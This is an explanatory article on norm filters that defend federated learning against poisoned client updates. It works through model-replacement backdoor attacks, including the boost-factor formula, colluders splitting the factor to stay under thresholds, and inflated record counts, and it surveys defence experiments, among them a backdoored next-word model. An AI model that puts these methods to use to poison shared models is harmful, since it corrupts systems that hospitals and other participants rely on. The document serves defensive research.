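# Norm-based filtering of client updates in federated learning and the risk of excluding honest clients with unusual data

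## Federated averaging and what the server receives

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server averages the changes from many clients, applies the average to the shared model and starts again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, list other uses in drug discovery, money-laundering detection and medical imaging.

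The server has to average client updates without seeing the data behind them, so a malicious client can dominate the average by multiplying its update by a large enough factor. A simple defence is the norm filter, in which the server measures the length of each update, compares it with a trusted reference length, and excludes any update whose length is too far from the reference. However, an honest client with unusual data may also send a long update, and its data may be more useful to the shared model than anyone else's.

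Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained a shared model on heart-disease records from four hospitals: 199 from Cleveland, 172 from Hungary, 85 from a US Veterans Affairs hospital and 30 from Switzerland. In runs with no attacker, the Swiss hospital sent the model changes that were farthest from the others. When Malkani replaced the plain average with several rules meant to resist attackers, every rule that works with four clients cut the Swiss hospital's influence to between 0.49 and 0.66 of an equal share. The Swiss hospital was honest, but the server could not have determined this from the four changes alone. A small dataset is not a reliable warning sign, because among six centres that trained a model on skin images, the largest, with 53.4% of the training images, lost influence in the same way.

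### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and each round has the same steps.

1. The server chooses n clients and sends each of them the current model, a list of numbers (the parameters) written w. When the clients are a few hospitals, all of them usually take part in every round. When they are phones, typically fewer than 1% are available at any given time, and one phone may take part only once.
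2. Each client trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to shift each parameter so that the model's error on the batch falls, shifts the parameters a little, and goes on to the next batch.
3. Each client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is the client update, written u_i for client i, and the client sends it to the server.
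4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to w. The next round starts from the result.

In symbols, with m_i for the number of training examples that client i reports:

new w = w + p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + p_n·u_n, where p_i = m_i / (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n)

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, combines the client updates using the weights p_i, which are 0.409, 0.354, 0.175 and 0.062 for the four hospitals. Suppose the three larger hospitals each return +0.1 for a parameter and the smallest, Switzerland, returns −0.3. FedAvg moves the parameter by 0.938 × 0.1 − 0.062 × 0.3, or about +0.075. An average that counted every hospital equally would leave it unchanged.

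The weights therefore favour some clients before any defence is applied. In Malkani's runs, weighting by size raised average accuracy on the heart data from 70.9% to 74.3%, while accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 66.6% to 63.0%.

Averaging also works better when all clients start a round from the same w. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged each pair. The average was poor when the two models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either model alone.

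### The length of an update

The update norm is the Euclidean length of an update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if the server sends out a model with parameters (1.0, 0.5, −0.3) and a client returns (1.2, 0.4, −0.1) after training, the update is (0.2, −0.1, 0.2). The squares add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09, so the norm is 0.3.

Updates to real models have far more entries, from a few thousand for a small classifier to many millions, but the norm is calculated the same way. The result is a single number that does not show the update's direction. For example, (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) both have a norm of 0.3, although they would push the model in exactly opposite directions.

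### Data heterogeneity

McMahan and colleagues named two properties that distinguish federated data from the data in an ordinary data centre. The data are non-IID, meaning that one client's examples do not represent the whole population, and unbalanced, meaning that some clients hold much more data than others. Both are forms of data heterogeneity. In classification experiments, the most common form is label skew, where clients hold different mixes of classes. For example, one hospital might see mostly severe cases and another mostly healthy people. Examples of the same class can also differ between clients, as handwritten digits do from one writer to the next.

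Few researchers have access to naturally divided data, so most take one public dataset and divide its examples among simulated clients. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. Its concentration parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, varied α, which an earlier split had fixed at 0.5. All clients end up with the same mix of classes as α grows without limit, and each client holds a single class as α approaches zero.

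For ten equally common classes, with α applied to each class, the formulas of the distribution give these values:

| α | Standard deviation of one class's share, around a mean of 10% | Chance that two random examples from one client belong to the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 percentage points | 55% |
| 0.5 | 12 percentage points | 25% |
| 10 | 3 percentage points | 11% |

With a perfectly even mix, the chance in the last column would be 10%. At α = 0.1, a typical client has many examples of one or two classes and almost none of the others. At 0.5, a few classes dominate and several rarely occur. At 10, every client holds all ten classes in roughly equal amounts.

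Values of α from different papers are not always comparable because papers can define α differently. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten classes their α = 1 corresponds to α = 0.1 in the table. At their α = 0.1, two examples from one client belong to the same class about 92% of the time.

Papers also differ in whether clients receive equal amounts of data. Hsu and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 500 images, which isolates label skew. The experiments in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead divide each class's examples among the clients in Dirichlet shares, so the clients' totals also differ. The value α = 0.5 remains a common choice, for instance in the medical-image experiments of *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026). In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) used this value to divide network traffic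 records among ten simulated oilfield sites that were training an intrusion detector together. All the sites were honest, yet over ten random draws they held between 6,572 and 38,532 records, and the proportion of attack traffic ranged from 14% to 95%.

Such skew hurts plain averaging even without an attack. In the most skewed settings that Hsu and colleagues tried, FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy on a ten-class image task, compared with 86.0% for training on pooled data. Server momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' average into each new one, raised accuracy to 76.9%.

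It is uncertain how closely such simulations resemble real federations. Wang and colleagues point out that Dirichlet splits assume all clients generate their data by the same random process, which may not hold for dissimilar users. They recommend the method for studying how an algorithm responds to different levels of heterogeneity, but caution against treating the result as a realistic federated dataset. Malkani's hospital data is a useful check because it came already divided, though each group has only four to six hospitals.

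### What an attacker wants and what it can change

An attacker who controls one or more clients may want the shared model to perform badly on every input. Or the attacker may want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give a chosen answer on certain inputs while it works normally on the rest. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies every green car as a bird and is otherwise as accurate as before.

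Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor. Aljumaily and colleagues made two of their ten sites malicious, and these sites set a trigger in three little-used features of half their attack records and labelled those records as normal traffic. After training with plain FedAvg, the attack success rate was 1.000, meaning the detector classified practically every triggered attack in the test data as normal. Its macro-F1 on the ordinary test data (an average score over all classes, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.706 to 0.693.

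An attacker can work through the data or through the update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training examples or their labels and lets the client train as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly and can send any list of numbers. Wang and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, and probably a weaker one, because a single client that alters its update can wreck the training, while serious damage through data alone may take many clients. Data poisoning is easier to carry out, though, because the attacker can influence what the client collects without breaking into the training software.

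Bad updates can come from malfunctions as well as attacks. Malkani lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment and errors in how a hospital maps its labels. In the literature, the term "Byzantine client" covers all these cases and means a client that may send any update, whether through malice or malfunction.

### What the server can and cannot see

In the simplest set-up, the server receives each full update and the number of examples the client reports using. If the group of clients is small and fixed, the server can also identify the sender and compare the update with that client's earlier ones. With phones, the server often lacks this history because devices usually take part without an identifier. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, the server receives only the sum of the updates.

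The server does not see the examples, the labels or the training. It also cannot check the reported number of examples, which the FedAvg weights depend on. Malkani assumes that hospitals report this number truthfully, and notes that a dishonest hospital could inflate it to gain influence.

An update still reveals a lot about a client's data. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated each site's mix of traffic classes from its updates, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. In 70% of cases, their top three guesses included the class most over-represented at the site, compared with 20% expected by chance. McMahan and colleagues had already noted that when a text model registers only which words occur, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a user has typed.

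Knowing a client's class mix does not show whether the client is honest. If a site relabels its attack records as normal traffic and then trains exactly as instructed, it sends the same update as an honest site whose records really carried those labels. No test that uses the update alone can tell the two apart. Such a test only measures how unusual an update is, and honest clients can be unusual too. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) shows that chance alone can put the updates of clients with few examples far from the rest, so distance is weak evidence against them. For a client with a large dataset from the same population, the same distance would be grounds for suspicion.

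The server can do better with its own evidence, such as a small clean dataset to train on for comparison. Wang and colleagues warn that such data is often unavailable in federated learning.

### Norm filters among other defences

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences by whether they filter client updates, weight them differently or modify them. Unlike norm filtering, norm clipping counts as modification, because it shrinks a long update to the permitted length and keeps it in the average.

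Four other rules appear in most comparisons, and two of them work on one parameter at a time. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions of these two. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

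Krum and multi-Krum select whole updates based on their distances from one another. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. Here n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious clients the server wants to withstand. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) report in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners clearly prefer multi-Krum, which has been more robust and trained faster in experiments.

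Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so a group of four hospitals cannot use it against even one. It also has to compare every pair of updates. A norm filter compares the norm of each update with a reference norm, without measuring the distances between updates.

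## How a scaling attack overrides the average

A norm filter can only work if malicious updates tend to be longer than honest ones. Attackers have a reason to scale up their updates, because each client has only a small share in the average. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues called this method model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), because the attacker replaces the shared model with its own. It is also called a scaling attack or boosting.

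### The boost factor

Suppose client 1 is malicious and wants the shared model to become x, a model it has trained to contain a backdoor. It could behave like an honest client and send x − w. With 100 equal clients, this update would move the shared model 1% of the way to x. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancels most of such a contribution and that the shared model soon forgets the backdoor.

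The attacker therefore multiplies the difference by a boost factor, β. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give the factor for clients with unequal amounts of data. Their formula includes a server learning rate η, a number by which the server multiplies the average before adding it to the model. Basic FedAvg has η = 1. One round is then:

new w = w + η·(p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + p_n·u_n)

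The attacker sends u_1 = β·(x − w), where

β = (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n) / (η·m_1) = 1 / (η·p_1)

The factor is the total data weight divided by the product of η and the attacker's own weight. After the server has applied the weight and the learning rate, the attacker's contribution is η·p_1·β·(x − w). Because η·p_1·β = 1, this is exactly x − w, and adding it to w gives x. The round ends at:

new w = x + η·(p_2·u_2 + … + p_n·u_n)

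The old model has dropped out of the equation. Only the attacker's model and the honest clients' contribution are left.

The less data a client has, the larger the factor it needs to replace the model. Among Malkani's four hospitals, with η = 1, Cleveland would need a factor of 2.4 and Switzerland 16.2. A client can lower its factor by reporting more examples than it has. If the Swiss hospital reported 300 records instead of 30, a factor of 2.5 would be enough, and its update would be much shorter.

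Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know η or the other clients' weights can raise the scaling factor a little each round and check how well the shared model has learned the backdoor.

### One attacker among 100 clients

In an example with 100 clients, equal amounts of data per client and a server learning rate of 1, β = 100. The attacker's model x is a distance of 2 from the current model, and the honest updates also have a length of about 2.

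If the attacker sends x − w unchanged, its update has an ordinary length, and the model moves by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. To move the model the full distance of 2, the attacker must send an update of length 200. The server then receives 99 updates of length about 2 and one that is 100 times as long, a difference that norm filters are designed to detect.

A length of 2 is realistic for an honest update to a small model. When Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients in each round, in most rounds 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2.

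The size of the gap also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a next-word model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and scaling by a factor of 80 gave a malicious update of length 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer word "palatable" raised the length to 89.5, and replacing it with the more common "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. Keeping "delicious" but changing "is" to "tastes" reduced it to 26.7. An attacker who can choose the sentence can therefore pick one that needs only a small change to the model.

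### Why the attack works best late in training

The new model is close to x only if the honest clients contribute little to the average. Suppose each of the 99 honest updates has length 2. If they are all at right angles to one another, their contribution has length 0.01 × 2 × √99, or about 0.2, so the new model is close to x. If they all point the same way, the length is 0.01 × 2 × 99 = 1.98, and the new model is almost as far from x as the old one was.

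Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that honest updates add up in the first rounds of training because all clients are teaching the model the same common patterns, such as frequent words. Later, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out. In their experiments, honest updates were almost orthogonal to one another. Sun and colleagues rely on a slightly different condition, that honest updates become small in norm once the model has nearly converged.

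A backdoor inserted too early also fades quickly, because the honest clients' next updates are still large and overwrite the parameters that hold it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted the same backdoor at different points of a 10,000-round run. Backdoors from the very early rounds soon faded, while those inserted after about round 1,000 tended to last for a long time.

In a small federation, there may be too few honest updates for them to cancel, even late in training. If the Swiss hospital attacked the other three, and their updates had length 2 and pointed in unrelated directions, their contribution to the average would still have length 1.1. In principle, the attacker could reach x exactly by subtracting the honest updates from its own, but it would have to know or estimate what the other clients are about to send.

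### How colluding attackers divide the factor

Several attackers in the same round can share the work. If z of them have equal weights and want the same model x, each sends β·(x − w)/z, and the average still moves by the full x − w. When their weights differ, each can use the factor 1/(η·P), where P is their combined weight. In the example with 100 clients, this gives:

| Attackers among 100 clients | Factor each one applies | Length of each malicious update | Compared with an honest update of length 2 |
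|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 times |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 times |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 times |

When attackers divide the scaling factor among themselves, the length of each update falls in proportion to their number. A threshold that easily catches a lone attacker may therefore let a group of 20 through. To divide the factor, though, the attackers have to coordinate and know how many of them are present, which changes from round to round if the server picks clients at random.

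Attackers can also scale their update by less than the factor that fully replaces the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked well with smaller factors, which give the update a smaller norm.

### The first experiments

Earlier work on poisoning had focused on attackers who alter training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared data poisoning with scaled updates on two tasks. In one, 100 simulated clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the attacker wanted cars with a particular feature, such as green paint, to be labelled as birds. In the other, 83,293 Reddit users were the clients for next-word prediction, with 100 taking part in each round. The boost factor was 100 in both tasks.

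A single attacker who scaled its update could insert a backdoor in a single round. Accuracy on the backdoor task rose immediately to almost 100% and then declined gradually, with no effect on ordinary accuracy. Even a weak word-prediction backdoor was still effective more than 20 rounds later. Training on poisoned data without scaling the update did not insert any backdoor in one round.

Scaling also helped attackers who took part repeatedly. On the image task, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. In word prediction, 8 malicious clients among 80,000 were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. Data poisoning needed 400 clients for the same result according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or 2,000, according to its results section.

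The image experiments favoured the attacker in that only malicious clients held pictures with the backdoor feature, so no honest client was teaching the model to label those pictures correctly.

### Tests against the trimmed mean and the median

In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) ran the scaling attack against several aggregation rules, including their own, which rescales client updates to the length of an update that the server computes itself. For most datasets they used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. To make the data uneven, they sent each training example with probability 0.5 to the group of clients associated with its class, and otherwise to one of the other groups.

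Each malicious client copied some of its training examples, added a trigger pattern to the copies, changed their labels to the attacker's target and trained on the enlarged set. It then multiplied its update by 100, the number of clients. Cao and colleagues set the trimmed mean to discard 20 values at each end, which in effect required knowing how many attackers there were.

The results below are for handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

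| Dataset and rule | Error without attack | Error under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain averaging | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 14% | 17% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 16% | 90% | 100% |
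| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 24% | 22% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 25% | 25% | 96% |

Under plain averaging, only the MNIST result is a hidden backdoor. An error of 90% with 100% attack success is exactly what a model would score if it gave every image the attacker's target label, and any operator would notice that. This probably happened because twenty clients each applied the full scaling factor of 100 instead of dividing it among themselves, so together they pushed the model about 20 times as far as their own training would have moved it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors above the replacement value did not harm word prediction, but these results suggest that this does not hold for every model.

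On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and the median were less accurate than plain averaging before any attack, and the attack still planted its backdoor with no visible loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that both rules limit a malicious value's influence without removing it. Suppose that, for some parameter, all 20 malicious values lie above the 80 honest ones. The trimmed mean discards the malicious values and the 20 lowest honest values, then averages the remaining 60. The median falls at about the 63rd percentile of the honest values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the trimmed mean shifts toward the malicious values by about 0.4 standard deviations and the median by about 0.3. Larger malicious values would not increase this shift, but a wider spread of honest values would, and uneven data widens the spread.

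Krum kept attack success to 7% on CIFAR-10, but its error there was 54% even without an attack, so it was a poor choice for this task.

Cao and colleagues also used a dataset that came already divided, with movement data from the smartphones of 30 people, 6 of them malicious. Under plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 81% of the time, while the error rose only from 3% to 4%.

### What later tests confirmed and revised

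The 2025 paper *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* closely repeats these tests, again with 100 clients and 20% of them malicious on the image datasets, and confirms that plain averaging is vulnerable. Attack success was 70% on MNIST and 68% on Fashion-MNIST, with errors above 60% on both. On the smartphone data, attack success was 91% with an error of only 5%.

The trimmed mean did much better than in 2020. Attack success against it fell from 85% to 1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 36% to 2% on the smartphone data. Some of the change may come from different training on Fashion-MNIST, where the learning rate was 1/3,200 instead of 0.006 and the error without attack was 18% instead of 10%. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and the median were still vulnerable to two related backdoor attacks, which had success rates of at least 96% against the trimmed mean and at least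 84% against the median.

Training settings can greatly affect how well a scaling attack works. When Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, raised the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the highest backdoor accuracy of FCBA, an attack that scales its updates, fell by 32 percentage points. Honest clients that learn faster send larger updates, which have more influence on the average relative to the attacker's. They also found that scaling can make the model diverge completely, which supports the explanation given above for the 90% errors.

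Model replacement also looked less dominant when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. Averaged over the defences, model replacement had an attack success rate of 58% on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10, and cut accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 70%. A simple attack that only poisons training data reached 73% and 74% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower success of scaling attacks to the many settings they need, which can make training fail when badly tuned. Several of the 17 defences also limit long updates, which puts scaled updates at a disadvantage.

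The number of attackers needed is also uncertain. When Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker was targeting, the backdoor weakened once fewer than about 1% of clients were malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had needed only 0.01% of clients to be malicious in word prediction. The tasks also differ, so the correctly labelled examples may not explain the whole gap.

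Researchers still treat the attack as a standard threat. *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat model, and *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) uses the same factor for equal clients, n/η with η = 1. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), however, describes replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

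## The norm test and the limit it sets on each client

In the example with 100 clients, the lone attacker's update has length 200 and the honest ones have length about 2. A server that rejects every update longer than 3 stops that attack. The attacker can still pass the test with an update of length 3 or less, but the threshold limits how far that update can move the model in one round, and the server can calculate the limit in advance.

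### The test step by step

The server starts the test with the updates u_1 to u_n and a threshold B. It often sets B = κ‖r‖, where r is a reference update it trusts, ‖r‖ is its length and κ is a multiplier chosen beforehand. The test then takes four steps.

1. The server computes the norm ‖u_i‖ of every update.
2. It accepts client i if ‖u_i‖ ≤ B and rejects it otherwise. The accepted clients form the set A, and |A| is their number.
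3. It adds up the accepted updates, divides the sum by |A| and adds the result to the model.
4. If A is empty, it keeps the old model and starts a new round.

In symbols, with the sum running over the clients in A:

new w = w + (1/|A|)·Σ u_i

Suppose five clients send updates of length 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.4 and 200, and the norm bound B is 3. The server averages the three shortest and drops the other two. The update of length 3.4 may come from an honest hospital with unusual patients, but the server drops it just as it drops the one of length 200.

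Implementations differ in whether a rejected client still counts in the average. Aljumaily and colleagues divide by |A|, as above, and give every accepted site the same weight. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, describes a variant called zeroing, which replaces a long update with zeros but keeps its weight. With zeroing, the server in the five-client example would divide the sum of the three accepted updates by five instead of three, so the model would move only 60% as far.

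Zeroing also measures length by default as the size of the largest entry instead of the Euclidean length. If a model has 2,319 parameters and every entry of an update is 0.1, the largest entry is 0.1 but the Euclidean length is 4.8, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't be reused for the other. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* presents zeroing mainly as protection against corrupted data from faulty clients, and recommends a loose threshold that adapts to the norms of earlier rounds.

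### Rejecting short updates as well

The steps above describe the one-sided test, which only rejects updates that are too long. A two-sided test also sets a minimum length. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, built one into a defence named SignGuard. With M for the median norm of the round, the server accepts client i if

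0.1 ≤ ‖u_i‖/M ≤ 3.0

If the median norm is 2, any update with a norm between 0.2 and 6 passes. Xu and colleagues deliberately set a loose lower limit because a short update does little harm to training, but they treat a very long one as a sign of malice.

A very short update may come from a free-rider, a client that wants the finished model without contributing any data. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, analysed the simplest case, in which the client returns the model unchanged. Its update then has length zero, which the server can easily detect. They also studied free-riders that add random noise to the returned model. These clients can give their updates any length, so a minimum length catches only free-riders that add too little noise or none.

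A free-rider also does limited damage to the model. With 100 equally weighted clients, one update of length zero makes the average 1% shorter and leaves its direction unchanged. Fraboni and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about local training, that the model still converges on average to the one the honest clients would have reached without free-riders. The lower limit therefore protects the honest clients' investment more than the model's accuracy.

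Honest clients can also send updates with small norms. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* that when clients differ mainly in how much data they hold, the best ones send larger updates. The other clients' updates therefore fall nearer the lower limit. Hardware can have the same effect. In *Thermo-FL*, Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues (2026) fine-tune language models on small devices that train fewer layers and send fewer entries when they overheat. Omitting entries can reduce an update's norm but never increase it. The Thermo-FL server begins its checks with a norm filter, where a strict minimum could penalise clients whose devices overheat.

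### How far accepted attackers can move the model

Suppose that f clients are malicious and that all of them pass the test. Their part of the change to the model is the sum of their updates divided by |A|. The length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths, and each accepted update has length at most B, so:

‖(1/|A|)·Σ u_i over the malicious clients‖ ≤ f·B/|A|

If fewer than f attackers pass, the limit still holds. The attackers reach it exactly when they all send updates of length B in the same direction. Aljumaily and colleagues prove the same result for their system, where B = κ‖r‖ and the limit is f·κ‖r‖/|A|. The limit holds whatever data the honest clients have, even if the attackers know B and work together.

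With 100 clients and B = 3, the server rejects the lone attacker's update of length 200. If the attacker instead sends an update of length 3, it can move the model by at most 3/100 = 0.03. Without the filter it could move the model by 200/100 = 2, so the test reduces its influence in one round by a factor of about 67. An honest client with an update of length 2 moves the model by 0.02, so an attacker at the threshold has 1.5 times the influence of an ordinary client.

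With B = 3, twenty attackers among the 100 clients could together move the model by up to 0.6. Each would need an update of length 10 to replace the model in one round, so the limit prevents that too, but by a smaller margin.

Attackers also reduce the weight of honest updates in the average, so the result can shift from the average of the accepted honest updates by slightly more than f·B/|A|. The shift is at most (f/|A|)·(B + ‖h‖), where h is the average of the accepted honest updates. For the lone attacker, with honest updates at right angles to one another and ‖h‖ about 0.2, this limit is 0.032.

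If the server uses FedAvg weights, which are proportional to each client's amount of data, the attackers' share of the accepted clients' total weight replaces f/|A| in the limit. Among Malkani's four hospitals, Switzerland has a share of 0.062 and could move the model by at most 0.062·B. If it reported 300 records instead of 30, its share would rise to 0.397 and its limit would rise more than sixfold. The norm test does not detect this, because the record count is not part of the update. Equal weights, as in Aljumaily and colleagues' system, remove the problem but also ignore real differences in how much data clients have.

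The norm test limits how far each client can move the model, but many attackers at that limit can still ruin it. Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and data spread evenly. The malicious clients reversed their gradients and scaled them to the filter's upper limit of 3. If every honest client sent the same gradient g, the average would be (40g − 30g)/50 = 0.2g, slowing training to a fifth of its normal speed. With the norm test alone, final accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 93.2% for plain averaging without an attack. Adding a test that groups clients by the signs of their gradient entries and by similarity raised accuracy to 92.4%.

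### Why rejecting honest clients weakens the limit

The limit f·B/|A| rises whenever the filter drops an honest client, because |A| is the number of accepted clients. The table shows this for 100 clients with 20 attackers, all of whom pass, and B = 3.

| Honest clients rejected, out of 80 | Accepted clients, \|A\| | Limit on the attackers' combined push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.75 |
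| 40 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| 80 | 20 | 3.00 |

In the last row, only attackers are left, and they can move the model by the full threshold. For this reason, Aljumaily and colleagues report the honest rejection rate throughout their results.

Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the limit directly, but can also raise it by excluding honest clients. Lowering B from 3 to 1.5 cuts the limit from 0.6 to 0.3 if the server still accepts all 100 clients. If the lower threshold also excludes 50 of the 80 honest clients, |A| falls to 50 and the limit returns to 0.6, so the server loses most of its honest data without gaining any protection. *RoFL* (2021) reports a similar trade-off in experiments, where the model converges poorly if the norm bound is too tight and an attacker can insert a backdoor if it is too loose.

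With zeroing, the server always divides by n, so the limit stays at f·B/n, or 0.6 in the example, however many honest clients it rejects. Dividing by n instead of |A| shrinks honest and malicious updates by the same factor, so it doesn't change the attackers' share of the step. The shorter step still keeps the model from making a large move in a round when few honest clients have passed.

### How the limit adds up over rounds

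The guarantee covers a single round. An attacker that pushes in the same direction every round can move the model by up to 0.03 each time, so it could reach its target, at a distance of 2, in 67 rounds. If B follows a reference norm that falls as training converges, the later steps are smaller, and the total movement is at most the sum of the per-round limits.

A malicious client can add up its pushes only if it takes part in more than one round. In a group of hospitals that all join every round, it can push each time. A phone that takes part only once gets a single push of 0.03, so an attacker would need to control many phones.

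It also depends on whether honest clients' updates counteract the shift. Each round, these clients train from the shifted model, and if the shift has made the model worse on their data, their updates partly undo it. This is less likely when the shift affects inputs they do not hold, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, where only malicious clients had pictures with the backdoor feature.

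Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, 2020) proved that limiting attackers' influence in each round may not be enough. Attackers can coordinate their updates across rounds and eventually make training diverge, even when all clients have the same kind of data. The proposed remedy combines repeated clipping with client momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one.

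### Sun and colleagues' test on handwritten digits

In an early experiment on norm limits, Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images from 3,383 writers, about 100 each, so the clients differed in realistic ways. In each round, 30 writers trained the model for five passes over their own data. One attacker was present in every round and tried to make the model read 7s drawn by certain writers as 1s.

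Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the threshold. It trained on its backdoor examples, repeatedly pulled its model back to within B/30 of the current one, and finally multiplied the difference by 30. The result was an update no longer than B. They tried three thresholds, which allow these movements per round by the formula above:

| Threshold B | Most the attacker can move the model in one round | Outcome |
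|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Stopped the backdoor, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy |
| 5 | 0.17 | Did not stop the backdoor without added noise |
| 10 | 0.33 | Looser than the bound of 5, which already failed |

Since honest updates were mostly shorter than 2, even the strictest threshold left nearly all of them unchanged.

Sun and colleagues then kept the threshold at 5 and added a small amount of Gaussian noise to each parameter. This weakened the backdoor more than the threshold alone had and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The amount of noise is unclear, because the text gives a variance of 0.025 and the figure's caption gives a standard deviation of 0.025. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16, more than six times the caption's figure. They borrowed the method from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide individual contributions, but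 added too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

In the experiment, the server clipped long updates to length B and kept them in the average instead of rejecting them. Sun and colleagues considered this equivalent to ignoring long updates, because an attacker who knows B never exceeds it. That is true for the attacker, but an honest client with an update of length 4 keeps most of its influence under clipping at B = 3 and loses all of it under rejection. Their finding that ordinary accuracy hardly suffered therefore cannot be applied to a norm filter, particularly for the few writers whose updates were longest.

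Later work has been less favourable to norm limits as a defence against backdoors. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that a single client can defeat norm bounding by scaling its update to the threshold, at any threshold that leaves the model useful.

### Aljumaily and colleagues' test on network traffic

Aljumaily and colleagues tested a norm filter that rejects updates that fail the test. Their system, PVBRF-ID, splits each update between two servers, which jointly check its norm and direction without seeing the update. They also ran a version without the direction check, which isolates the effect of the norm test.

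The task was to sort network traffic into 15 classes, one normal and 14 kinds of attack. The data were about 223,000 records sampled from a public dataset of 2.2 million, with 80 features kept for each. 20% of each class was set aside for testing, and a clean root dataset of 1,500 records was set aside for the servers, which trained on it each round to obtain r. The rest was divided unevenly among the ten simulated oilfield sites, using the Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. Each site trained a small neural network for 30 steps per round, over 30 rounds, and the whole experiment was run ten times with different random seeds.

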